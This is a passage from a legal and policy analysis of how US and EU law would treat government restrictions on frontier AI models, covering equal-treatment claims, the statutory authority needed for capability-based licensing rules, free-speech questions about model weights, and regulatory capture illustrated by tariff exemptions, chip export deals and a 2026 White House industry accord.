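The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates. Lin held that these measures went well beyond a customer's decision, and that Anthropic would win even under the test more lenient to the government. An export control is plainly regulation, so Commerce could not have claimed that extra freedom. But Lutnick's letter contained none of Hegseth's language, so retaliation would have been harder to prove. Lin distinguished a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above hers, had upheld an order based on security concerns despite hostile remarks in accompanying talking points.

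### Two equally capable models, one restriction

Suppose models A and B each break into a test network in 140 of 200 runs, and the government restricts only A. A's maker might try any of the claims in this table.

| Claim | What A's maker has to prove | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | The order took away a protected interest without a fair chance to respond | Adequate notice, or real urgency and a prompt hearing afterwards |
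| Like cases alike, under the APA | The agency had decided a similar case differently and did not explain why | A relevant difference, no earlier decision about B, or a statute that excludes APA review |
| Class of one | Officials intentionally treated A worse than B with no rational basis | Almost any plausible difference |
| Bill of attainder | A legislature singled out A's maker and punished it | A preventive purpose, or an order that came from an agency |
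| Retaliation | The maker's speech helped cause the restriction | Proof that officials would have restricted A anyway |
| Free speech challenge to a law naming A | The law burdens protected speech | An important interest unrelated to speech, and a law that fits it |

The identical scores matter most to the APA and class-of-one claims. They also help a retaliation claim, because a company that can rule out capability as the reason for the restriction has a better chance of showing that the reason was its speech. They don't affect the due process claim, since A's maker is owed a hearing even if the government also restricts B.

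The government might say that A has weaker safeguards than B. That would be a good reason to treat them differently if the test measured the models with their safeguards off, because ordinary users could get more dangerous help from A. It would normally defeat both the APA and class-of-one claims. A's maker should ask whether officials tried the same bypasses on B. If they didn't, the apparent difference may only reflect which model they tested. That omission would help A's maker under the APA if the agency had already cleared B, but a court hearing a class-of-one claim might accept the agency's guess that B's safeguards are stronger.

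Wider release is easier to check. If anyone can use A while only 20 approved companies can use B, more people could misuse A. This is part of the best explanation for why Fable 5 received an order in June and GPT-5.6 did not. It would not explain a restriction on A if both models were public.

If A's maker refused to fix a fault, that could justify restricting A even if B had the same fault, provided B's maker had agreed to fix it. But this reason depends entirely on what one company did, so A's maker has a strong claim to a hearing about it. After the Fable 5 talks, for example, the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused a fix at all. A written request describing the fault and setting a deadline would have settled much of that dispute. Such a request would also help a court separate the refusal from any public criticism the company made at the same time, which was very difficult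 in the Pentagon cases.

A's maker may struggle to learn anything about B. Four House members asked Commerce for the results of any tests of comparable models, and a company could ask for them in court. On an APA claim, however, it would normally be limited to the agency's own record. Lin noted that constitutional claims allow evidence from outside that record, and courts in her region often let the parties demand documents from each other. A constitutional claim may therefore be worth bringing partly for the evidence the company could obtain.

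Even if A's maker wins its unequal-treatment claim completely, A might stay restricted, because the government can cure the unequal treatment by restricting B too. A's maker would then be no better off, except that its competitor would face the same restriction.

### The EU's principle of equal treatment

EU law gives A's maker a better starting point than American law does. A general principle of EU law bars EU institutions from treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without objective justification. The court first decides whether the situations are comparable in light of the measure's purpose. If they are, the institution must show that the difference in treatment rests on an objective and reasonable criterion connected to a lawful aim, and is proportionate to that aim. In *Arcelor* (2008), a steelmaker objected that the EU's carbon market covered steel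 plants but not chemical plants. The Court of Justice agreed that the two were comparable because both emitted greenhouse gases, but upheld the difference because adding so many chemical plants would have made a new system much harder to run. The European Commission would therefore have to justify restricting A and not B, whereas in an American class-of-one case A's maker would have to rule out every rational explanation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives the company a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm it.

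## What must a general capability rule show to survive in court?

A general rule must be authorised by statute, follow the procedure Congress requires, and come with reasons for its threshold. If it requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model, it probably also needs safeguards for free speech. Applying the same rule to everyone avoids most of the equal-treatment claims that an order against one company invites, but it doesn't meet any of these requirements. President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs of 2025 covered imports from every trading partner, but six of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected them in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) because the statute he relied on did not authorise tariffs.

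### Clear words from Congress

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' usual practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although a careful and consistent reading by the agency may persuade them. Congress can still give an agency room to choose. If a statute told an agency to define "dangerous cyber capability", a court would check that the definition stayed within the statute's limits and that the agency had reasoned properly, but it would not choose the definition itself.

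Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a large new power must show that Congress clearly authorized it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to let it push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court thought this would restructure the energy market, and held that the agency lacked the "clear congressional authorization" needed for a power of that significance.

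General rules are more vulnerable to the major questions doctrine than orders naming one firm. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine "approval regulation", under which developers would need a government licence to train or release advanced models. They are certain it would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. A letter about two models is easier to defend as a routine use of an old power, even if a series of such letters would create the same policy.

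The tariff ruling helps opponents of an AI licensing rule less than the vote suggests. President Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Only three of the six justices in the majority used the major questions doctrine. They said it has no exception for emergency statutes, and noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's half-century history. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The reasoning also depended heavily on Congress's control of taxation, which a licence for AI models would not involve. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, had argued in a 2025 case that the doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy, and the government would say that an AI rule concerns both. Still, an agency that claimed the power to license AI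 under a decades-old statute would have to explain why no one had recognized that power before.

### Is any existing statute enough?

Lawyers who have searched existing law for a power to license AI models have mostly concluded that there isn't one. Bullock (2024) ranked a dozen candidates in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum published by the Institute for Law & AI. The most promising included the Defense Production Act, the export regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers, but these could achieve only some of the aims of a licensing system. Bullock concluded that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation".

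President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their most powerful models, and nobody challenged this in court before President Trump rescinded the executive order in 2025. The Act lets the President put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Mark and Scher point out that it exists to secure supplies, whereas a licensing rule would restrict them. The Act also lets the government gather information from industry, but Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that this extends to making a company hand over a model for testing. The Act might support a duty to report test results, but it is a poor basis for forbidding a release.

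IEEPA's wording is more suitable because it lets the President "prevent or prohibit" certain transactions, including exports. But the threat must come largely from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property involved. Either condition would be hard to meet when an American company releases its own model to American users. Ball and Frazier dismiss IEEPA as a stretch. Executive Order 14409 invoked no statute, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory permit scheme with no plausible statute behind it.

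The best candidate is ECRA, the export-control statute, though it covers only exports and related transfers. Commerce could require a licence before foreigners use any model that passes a hacking test. Because developers struggle to sort users by nationality, such a rule might keep the model from Americans too, as the June letter did. Commerce would again have to show that using a model remotely counts as an export. In November 2026 it regulated some remote access to chips without relying on that claim, by controlling what the chips are used for. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restricts the use of advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

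After the June letter, Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to create a proper framework if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had similarly asked for the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism.

A new statute could supply the authority and also contain the definition itself. As LawAI notes, some legal challenges that can defeat a definition in a regulation don't work against the same definition in a statute. Legislators need not compile a record or answer comments, so California's figure of 10^26 operations is safer in court than the same figure would be in an agency's rule. But only legislators can change a figure set by statute. Congress could put a broad definition in the statute and let an agency write and update the detailed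 test, which would then have to survive the challenges described below.

### Notice, comment and emergencies

An agency making a rule under the APA must answer the significant comments it receives. Mark and Scher say it must respond to every comment, but courts don't require that. One unanswered objection can be enough to stop a rule. The EPA wrote an air pollution plan for 23 states, using cost estimates that assumed all of them would take part. Commenters asked what would happen if some dropped out, and lower courts then temporarily kept the plan from applying to 12 of them. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended the plan because the agency had probably not given a reasoned answer. Developers would ask an AI agency similar questions, such as whether the rule still makes sense if foreign companies release equally capable models that anyone can download.

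Mark and Scher describe two White House reviews of a general rule, each lasting up to 90 days, with a comment period of 30 to 60 days between them. Together these can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting. A rule that collects information from ten or more people also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. They estimate that approval takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Federal regulations treat any reporting duty in a general rule as affecting ten or more people, even if only five developers meet the threshold. A demand for information from one company does not need this approval.

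A model beat the UK's hardest hacking test the first time AISI used it, so a rule built around one test could be out of date before it took effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. That would make updates faster but remove the stage at which outsiders can point out a bad test.

The APA already lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted a good cause claim for rules that let the government revoke the certificates of pilots it considered security threats. The agencies issued the rules more than a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the court agreed that waiting for comments could leave dangerous pilots with their certificates.

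The same court was much stricter in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). The EPA had issued an emergency rule that let truck engine makers keep selling engines that broke a new pollution limit if they paid a penalty. The rule was written in general terms, but only one manufacturer, Navistar, needed it. Navistar's competitors sued and won. The court said that good cause is a narrow exception and that saving one company from its own business choices was not an emergency.

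An AI agency would have a good case for issuing a rule without advance notice if a model with a newly discovered ability was days from release. It could also argue that notice would make developers rush out their models before the rule took effect. Courts accepted a similar argument in the 1970s, when announcing fuel-price measures early could have disrupted the market. The argument is weaker for a rule that officials have been preparing for a year. An agency might instead use the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions, but it would have to show that the rule really concerned one of those functions. A duty on American developers to test models for American customers might not qualify.

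Commerce avoids these problems when it acts under ECRA, which exempts it from the APA. Morrison Foerster reports that Commerce filed its November chip rule for public inspection on a Monday and made it effective that Thursday. A general rule under ECRA can therefore take effect almost as quickly as a letter to one company, although officials still need time to write it.

### When the key test is classified

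Comments are of little use if nobody outside the government can see the evidence. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit faulted the EPA for basing pollution limits on tests without disclosing the methods in time for companies to criticise them. In 2008, the court applied the same principle to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had redacted parts of the staff studies it published. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, doubted that the APA supports this requirement, and the Supreme Court might agree with him.

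Neither case involved classified information. An AI agency could show a classified test to a judge in private, but the judge could not easily tell whether the test's simulated network was realistic. Outside experts would be best placed to assess that, but they might not be allowed to see the test.

The agency would do better to classify only the network and publish the test conditions and the pass mark. It could also release a practice network and show that models perform about equally well on it and on the classified one. Developers with security clearances could inspect the classified network.

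Keeping the pass mark secret would be much riskier. The APA normally protects people from rules the government should have published but didn't, with an exception for properly classified material. A company penalised under a secret pass mark would therefore rely on the Constitution, which requires fair notice of what the law forbids. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem only because its framework is voluntary.

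### Why the line lies where it does

An agency can defend a numerical threshold in court without proving that it is the only right one. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), the FCC had freed local telephone companies from some price controls once rivals had installed equipment in a set share of a city's switching offices. For some services the share was 15%, and the companies gained more freedom at 50%. Rivals said installed equipment was a poor measure of competition. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule because equipment is expensive and hard to move, so it was reasonable evidence that competitors meant to stay. The court would reject a threshold only if it was patently unreasonable and had no relationship to the underlying problem.

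Training compute would probably pass this test, since more compute usually means a more capable model. But a proxy that satisfies a court can still be inaccurate. In 2012 the FCC suspended its telephone thresholds after finding that they did not reflect competition well.

In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the D.C. Circuit struck down a limit on the size of cable companies because the FCC had not properly accounted for competition from satellite television. Congress had told the FCC to set a limit, and the FCC barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's pay-television subscribers, so that no single company could kill a new channel by refusing to carry it. But satellite television had by then taken a large share of the market, which gave a rejected channel other ways to reach viewers. The court had already rejected an earlier 30% limit for similar reasons in 2001. It cancelled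 the new rule outright, partly because the limit restricted the companies' speech.

The FCC lost because its explanation for the number 30 no longer fitted the market, not because 30 was more arbitrary than 15 or 50. AI rules face the same danger. If an agency adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2027 based on evidence about 2024 models, developers could show that much smaller models had the same abilities by then. The agency would have to use recent evidence or explain why the old evidence still held.

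### Changing the rule later

An agency with a capability rule will have to revise it often, and *FCC v. Fox* (2009) makes this easier. The FCC had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could break its indecency rules. The Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change, have good reasons for it and stay within its statute, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

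An agency can lose in court if it ignores how people have relied on an existing policy, as *DHS v. Regents* (2020) shows. The Trump administration had ended a programme that gave work permission and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people brought to the United States as children. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because officials had not considered how people had built their lives around the programme, or whether to keep the protection from deportation and end only the other benefits.

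Suppose an agency lowers its pass mark from 50% to 30% while a developer is halfway through an expensive training run. Under *Fox* and *Regents*, the agency would have to consider that spending and whether to exempt models already in training. It could still decide that the danger mattered more. It could also weaken the developer's claim to have relied on the old mark by announcing from the start that it will review the test every six months, since a developer can't reasonably count on a number the agency has promised to revisit.

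A company that applies for a licence while the standards are still developing has less protection. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had misled them about the studies it wanted, then rejected their applications for lacking those studies. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency had not changed its position unfairly, because its earlier guidance had been too noncommittal for the companies to rely on. A court could likewise rule against a developer that trained a model relying on a vague conversation with officials.

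### Are AI models speech?

A requirement to get a licence before speaking is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust. Whether requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint depends on whether the model, or some part of it, counts as speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it does.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably not model weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. They would protect a model's answers as the user's speech. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged the requirement to get an export licence before publishing encryption software. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, but only on source code, which people can read. The court later withdrew the opinion,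 so it is not binding precedent.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, comes close to the reverse view. He gives algorithms weaker protection because they mostly tell a machine how to do something. He argues that weights deserve the strongest protection because they encode a collection of human writing that the developer has selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court has protected people who compile other people's speech, and Paradis notes that a digital photograph, like a model's weights, is unreadable until software decodes it. If he is right, laws aimed at a model's size or design must survive strict scrutiny, which means they must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest.

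The photograph is a good answer to the claim that speech must be readable in its raw form, but not to the stronger objection that the government wants to regulate what a model does. A model that breaks into a network acts on the world, whatever its training data expressed. Courts have often upheld limits on software because of its function, even when they accepted that the code was partly speech. Paradis himself allows for rules aimed at hazardous capabilities. On his view, a rule triggered by a hacking test would be easier to defend than one triggered by training compute, which measures size.

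Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher list four, which courts developed in cases about film censorship and other permits:

1. The rule states clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. Officials decide promptly.
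3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

These safeguards would add little work for a well-run agency, but the export-control system used against Anthropic lacks most of them. Commerce's letter set no standard for approval, ECRA restricts review, and the presumption of denial puts the burden on the applicant. Mark and Scher say the safeguards are unnecessary if a court considers the licence content-neutral, meaning it doesn't depend on what anyone says. Even then, the Supreme Court has required standards clear enough to guide officials and allow review.

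A duty to publish test results raises a separate problem, because it makes a company speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a California law that requires AI developers to summarise their training data. But he applied a stricter test than courts have usually applied to factual disclosures by businesses, and xAI appealed. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advise legislators to require facts, not opinions. "The model succeeded in 120 of 200 runs" is a fact, but a company could object to having to publish a statement that the model poses an unacceptable risk, because that is a judgement.

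A rule can also be too vague to enforce. When the FCC's indecency case returned to the Supreme Court in 2012, the broadcasters won because the FCC had applied its new policy to programmes broadcast before it announced the change. An early version of California's SB 1047 shows how a capability rule might have a similar problem. As LawAI describes it, the bill covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, judged by commonly used benchmarks. It did not specify which benchmarks, or what to do if their results conflicted. Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can ask the agency for guidance, but less when the penalties are criminal or the rule affects speech. A rule that uses a named test with a published score avoids most of this problem.

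### A rule based on half of 200 runs

Suppose an agency proposes to require a licence for "any model that completes a specified cyber range in at least half of 200 runs". A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks. If the APA applies, the agency's record would need:

- the statute that lets it license models, with an explanation of why this rule falls within it;
- evidence that success on the range predicts success against real networks;
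- reasons for choosing half, including what would happen at 10% or 90%;
- reasons for the test conditions, such as the computing budget, the model's starting access and whether its safeguards are on;
- results for current models, including downloadable ones, to show whom the rule would cover;
- the alternatives it considered, such as requiring only a report or allowing release to approved customers;
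- answers to the serious comments;
- a deadline for licensing decisions and a plan for replacing the test.

The rule should also say whose test runs count, because a model near the threshold could, by chance alone, score above it in the agency's tests and below it in the developer's. The exact threshold is otherwise fairly safe, since a court would not ask why the agency chose 50% instead of 48%.

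The likeliest point of failure is authority, because no current statute clearly lets an agency license the domestic release of a model. If Congress passed one, the weakest part would be the reason for requiring success in half of the runs. An attacker can try more than once. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

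At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, an attacker could make ten attempts for $1,680. Critics would therefore say the rule leaves dangerous models unlicensed. The agency could reply that a failed attack alerts the defenders, so an attacker may not get a second chance and needs a reliable model. That is sensible, but the agency would need evidence, and a range like Zero Energy could not supply any because it had no security team watching for intruders. The agency would have to run tests against active defenders before it issued the rule. If it waited until a company sued, the court could not use the results to uphold the rule.

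## Which form is easier for companies or officials to capture?

Companies have more ways to influence a general rule than an order that names one firm, but officials can more easily abuse the order. Orders also let companies bargain in private, so they are probably the riskier form when nobody supervises the officials. The best quantitative evidence comes from US tariff exemptions. In a programme with little oversight, companies that had donated to the president's party had more success getting exemptions than others, and companies that had donated to his opponents had less. In another programme, overseen by an inspector general, donations made no measurable difference.

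### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Established firms especially want the state to keep out new competitors. For example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since Congress created it in 1938. People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his article.

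Almost any regulation makes someone better off, so Stigler's approach of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it is too easy a test. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter one. Someone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss accept that this test may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

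They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. Weak capture is a reason to repair a regulation but not to abolish it.

The hardest part of showing capture is defining the public interest. Engstrom (2013) points out that a claim of capture depends on what policy would have looked like without it, which nobody can observe. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket using the aims Congress wrote into the statute. This works fairly well for a law such as California's SB 53, where the legislature explained what it wanted, but less well for a letter about two AI models under a 2018 export statute.

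Political favouritism is a different problem from capture by companies. Officials use their power for their own ends, such as rewarding supporters or punishing critics. They can do this without any company persuading them, and the company involved may be the victim. The two problems can also occur together, as when a company donates to a party and then gets a licence that its competitors don't.

### How companies bend a general rule

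A rule can target firms without naming them. In the early 1930s, railways wanted to limit new competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler also compared truck weight limits across the 48 states and found that they were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (trucks competed mostly on short ones) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. The link with road surfaces fits a legitimate reason for weight limits, protecting weak roads, so the railways had influence but not complete control.

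An AI threshold offers the same opportunity, because each of the few frontier companies can argue for setting it just above its own figure.

Large companies can also benefit from a rule that covers everyone, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a safety framework and an annual audit cost $4 million. That is 2% of revenue for a developer with $200 million a year, and 0.02% for one with $20 billion. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman made this point about drug approval and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms, which led many smaller banks to leave the market.

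But regulation sometimes favours small firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. An exemption for small AI developers may therefore be good policy, a favour to start-ups and their investors, or both.

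Regulators also depend on the companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that tests and benchmarks built by AI companies can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Under a capability-based trigger, whoever designs the test has a large say in which models pass it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that groups outside the AI industry could also try to capture a regulator to protect themselves, because AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, health care companies and many others.

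Some evidence suggests that businesses have more influence over general rules than others do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but other commenters had no comparable effect. This shows that public comment gives an advantage to those who can afford to use it well, but it doesn't prove capture, because businesses may simply have sent better evidence.

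Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen said companies gained influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews record a small group's impressions from before the events of 2025 and 2026 and don't measure what companies achieved. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, which is nearly the opposite of Stigler's fear that large firms would use strict regulation to keep out competitors. If companies block general rules, officials who want to act quickly will have only their older powers over individual firms.

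### What happened to New York's law

The RAISE Act is useful for comparing the two fears because its terms changed so much. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version omits the ban and cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent. It also assigns the heavier duties based on developers' annual revenue instead of their spending on computation.

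The changes to the bill look more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation, than like the entry barriers in Stigler's theory. Large developers got lighter duties, and so did some start-ups. A start-up that had spent $150 million on computation but earned little would have had the full duties under the original bill and avoids most of them under the final one.

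Companies wanted a weaker law. But it is hard to show that the change hurt the public, because the final version closely follows California's law and so spares developers from running two compliance systems. Hochul may also have preferred matching laws for her own reasons.

The campaign continued after she signed. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, had already announced that it would oppose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. Legislators who draft a general rule therefore hear from companies on both sides. This makes it harder for any one company to dictate the terms, but both sides represent large developers.

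### How orders go wrong

An official who can name one company can reward or punish it without justifying the same treatment for its competitors. A punished company can then negotiate privately to have the penalty lifted. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic ended in roughly this way, though the company's commitments may all have been sensible safety measures.

Competitors can also start a case. The report that led to the June order came from Amazon, which sells its own AI models. Nothing suggests Amazon acted in bad faith, since it is also a major investor in Anthropic and the NSA confirmed the flaw. Still, a company can easily cause trouble for a rival with a private tip, particularly if officials don't run the same tests on its own models.

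Lists of approved customers allow another kind of favour. A cybersecurity company with early access to Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 can find flaws that its competitors will miss. Officials who approve customers one at a time can help a friendly company by approving it and hurt an unfriendly one just by answering slowly.

### What tariff exemptions show about favouritism

In 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods and let American importers apply for exemptions, product by product. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies. The US Trade Representative's office approved 14.6% of them.

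The researchers compared the results with each company's lobbying and political donations in the 2016 election cycle. Companies made the donations at least two years before the tariffs, so they could not have been donating to obtain exemptions. The table gives the estimated effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies typically differ. For Republican donations, one standard deviation was only about $35,000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations improved odds of avoiding Trump tariffs, study finds* (2024).

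| One standard deviation more in | Change in chance of approval | Starting from 14.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.94 points | About 18.5% |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 points | About 11.2% |
| Lobbying spending | +2.15 points | About 16.8% |

Companies that lobby might do better simply because they explain their cases well. This could account for the lobbying result, and perhaps for the effect of Republican donations if donors had better access, but it can't easily explain why donations to Democrats made approval less likely. Fotak and colleagues take that result as evidence that officials were rewarding friends and punishing opponents. The pattern also held among cases where several companies requested an exemption for the same product and received different answers.

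Applications that met the published criteria were also more likely to succeed. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political connections there would have been about 930 approvals, rather than the actual total of just over 1,020. That difference of about 90 understates the distortion, because it subtracts the companies that lost exemptions from those that gained them. The study covers only one administration, as Fotak and colleagues acknowledge in a summary for the Cato Institute, and it can't rule out every other difference between Republican and Democratic donors as an explanation.

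By comparison, Fotak and colleagues found no connection between donations and approvals for exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs in the same year. The Commerce Department ran that programme, and an inspector general oversaw it. Oversight is a plausible reason for the different result, but the agency and procedure were also different. Even so, the inspector general warned in 2019 that undocumented conversations between officials and interested companies gave an appearance of improper influence.

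These findings apply most directly to AI export licences and lists of approved customers, where officials also grant exceptions to a general ban. They are less relevant to an urgent order to withdraw one model. Such an order attracts far more attention than an application about a machine part, and that attention may discourage favouritism. But the order also involves much more money, and senior officials deal with the company personally.

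### Nvidia, AMD and the price of a licence

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met President Trump. In August the government began to grant licences after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

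Two parts of the Carpenter and Moss test are easy to apply here. Policy shifted in the companies' favor within four months, and Nvidia openly sought the change. The harder part is whether the change harmed the public, which is disputed. Officials argued that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best chips and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they were right, the lobbying corrected a mistake. Critics replied that the chip was still useful for running advanced AI models.

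The payment is harder to defend. Giving the government 15% of the revenue didn't make the chips safer to sell, and if they were already safe enough, there was no security reason to charge for a licence. ECRA also forbids fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Neither company had much reason to sue over a deal that reopened a market worth billions of dollars, and a smaller chipmaker might never have got the meeting.

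The arrangement gave the government a financial interest in approving sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds, though it was not bribery, because the money was meant for the Treasury. In January 2026 the administration adopted a more general approach, with a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and published conditions for exporting them to China. A new competitor could at least read those terms, but they still tied government revenue to the sales.

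### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

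Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft of the accord. He had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg circulated a text before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Huang gathered support. Administration officials also helped to shape the text, according to Stan (2026) in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The page the executives signed had no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon sent leaders to the lunch but did not sign.

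*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on with the administration's AI task force in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

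This is a set of promises by six named companies, not a general rule or an order, and a developer with an equally dangerous model can stay out. The industry clearly influenced the text, but calling that capture requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative was no federal action, the public gained something, because California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Inaction is a realistic comparison because Trump had promised that same day not to restrict AI development.

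The public may have lost if the accord replaces something stronger. Senators were already discussing a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. The accord says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps", so a text that began with Zuckerberg could become the starting point for a law. Senators could still add penalties and require that auditors be chosen independently. If they instead drop the power to block models and cite the accord as the reason, the case that this was capture will be much stronger.

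### Why closeness to industry isn't always capture

A regulator of AI needs information that only developers have. Government testers, for example, need a developer's help to run a model with its safeguards off. An agency that refused to deal with developers would be independent but would know very little. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that companies share information more readily with a regulator they trust, and that voluntary compliance can be cheaper and more effective than enforcement. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* similarly argues that an agency open to industry influence may learn more from the industry.

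An agency can depend on industry expertise without being captured, as long as it can reject the companies' advice. It can reduce the dependence by hiring its own specialists and paying for outside tests, but it will still need the companies' cooperation. If it sometimes adopts a test that the leading developers opposed, that is fairly good evidence that it can reject their advice.

Supporters of individual orders can also argue that these orders reach powerful firms that a negotiated rule would spare. The June letter reached Anthropic, whereas the state laws give officials no power to withdraw a model, partly because legislators negotiated with the industry. A rule that officials must agree on with every large developer may end up inconveniencing none of them.

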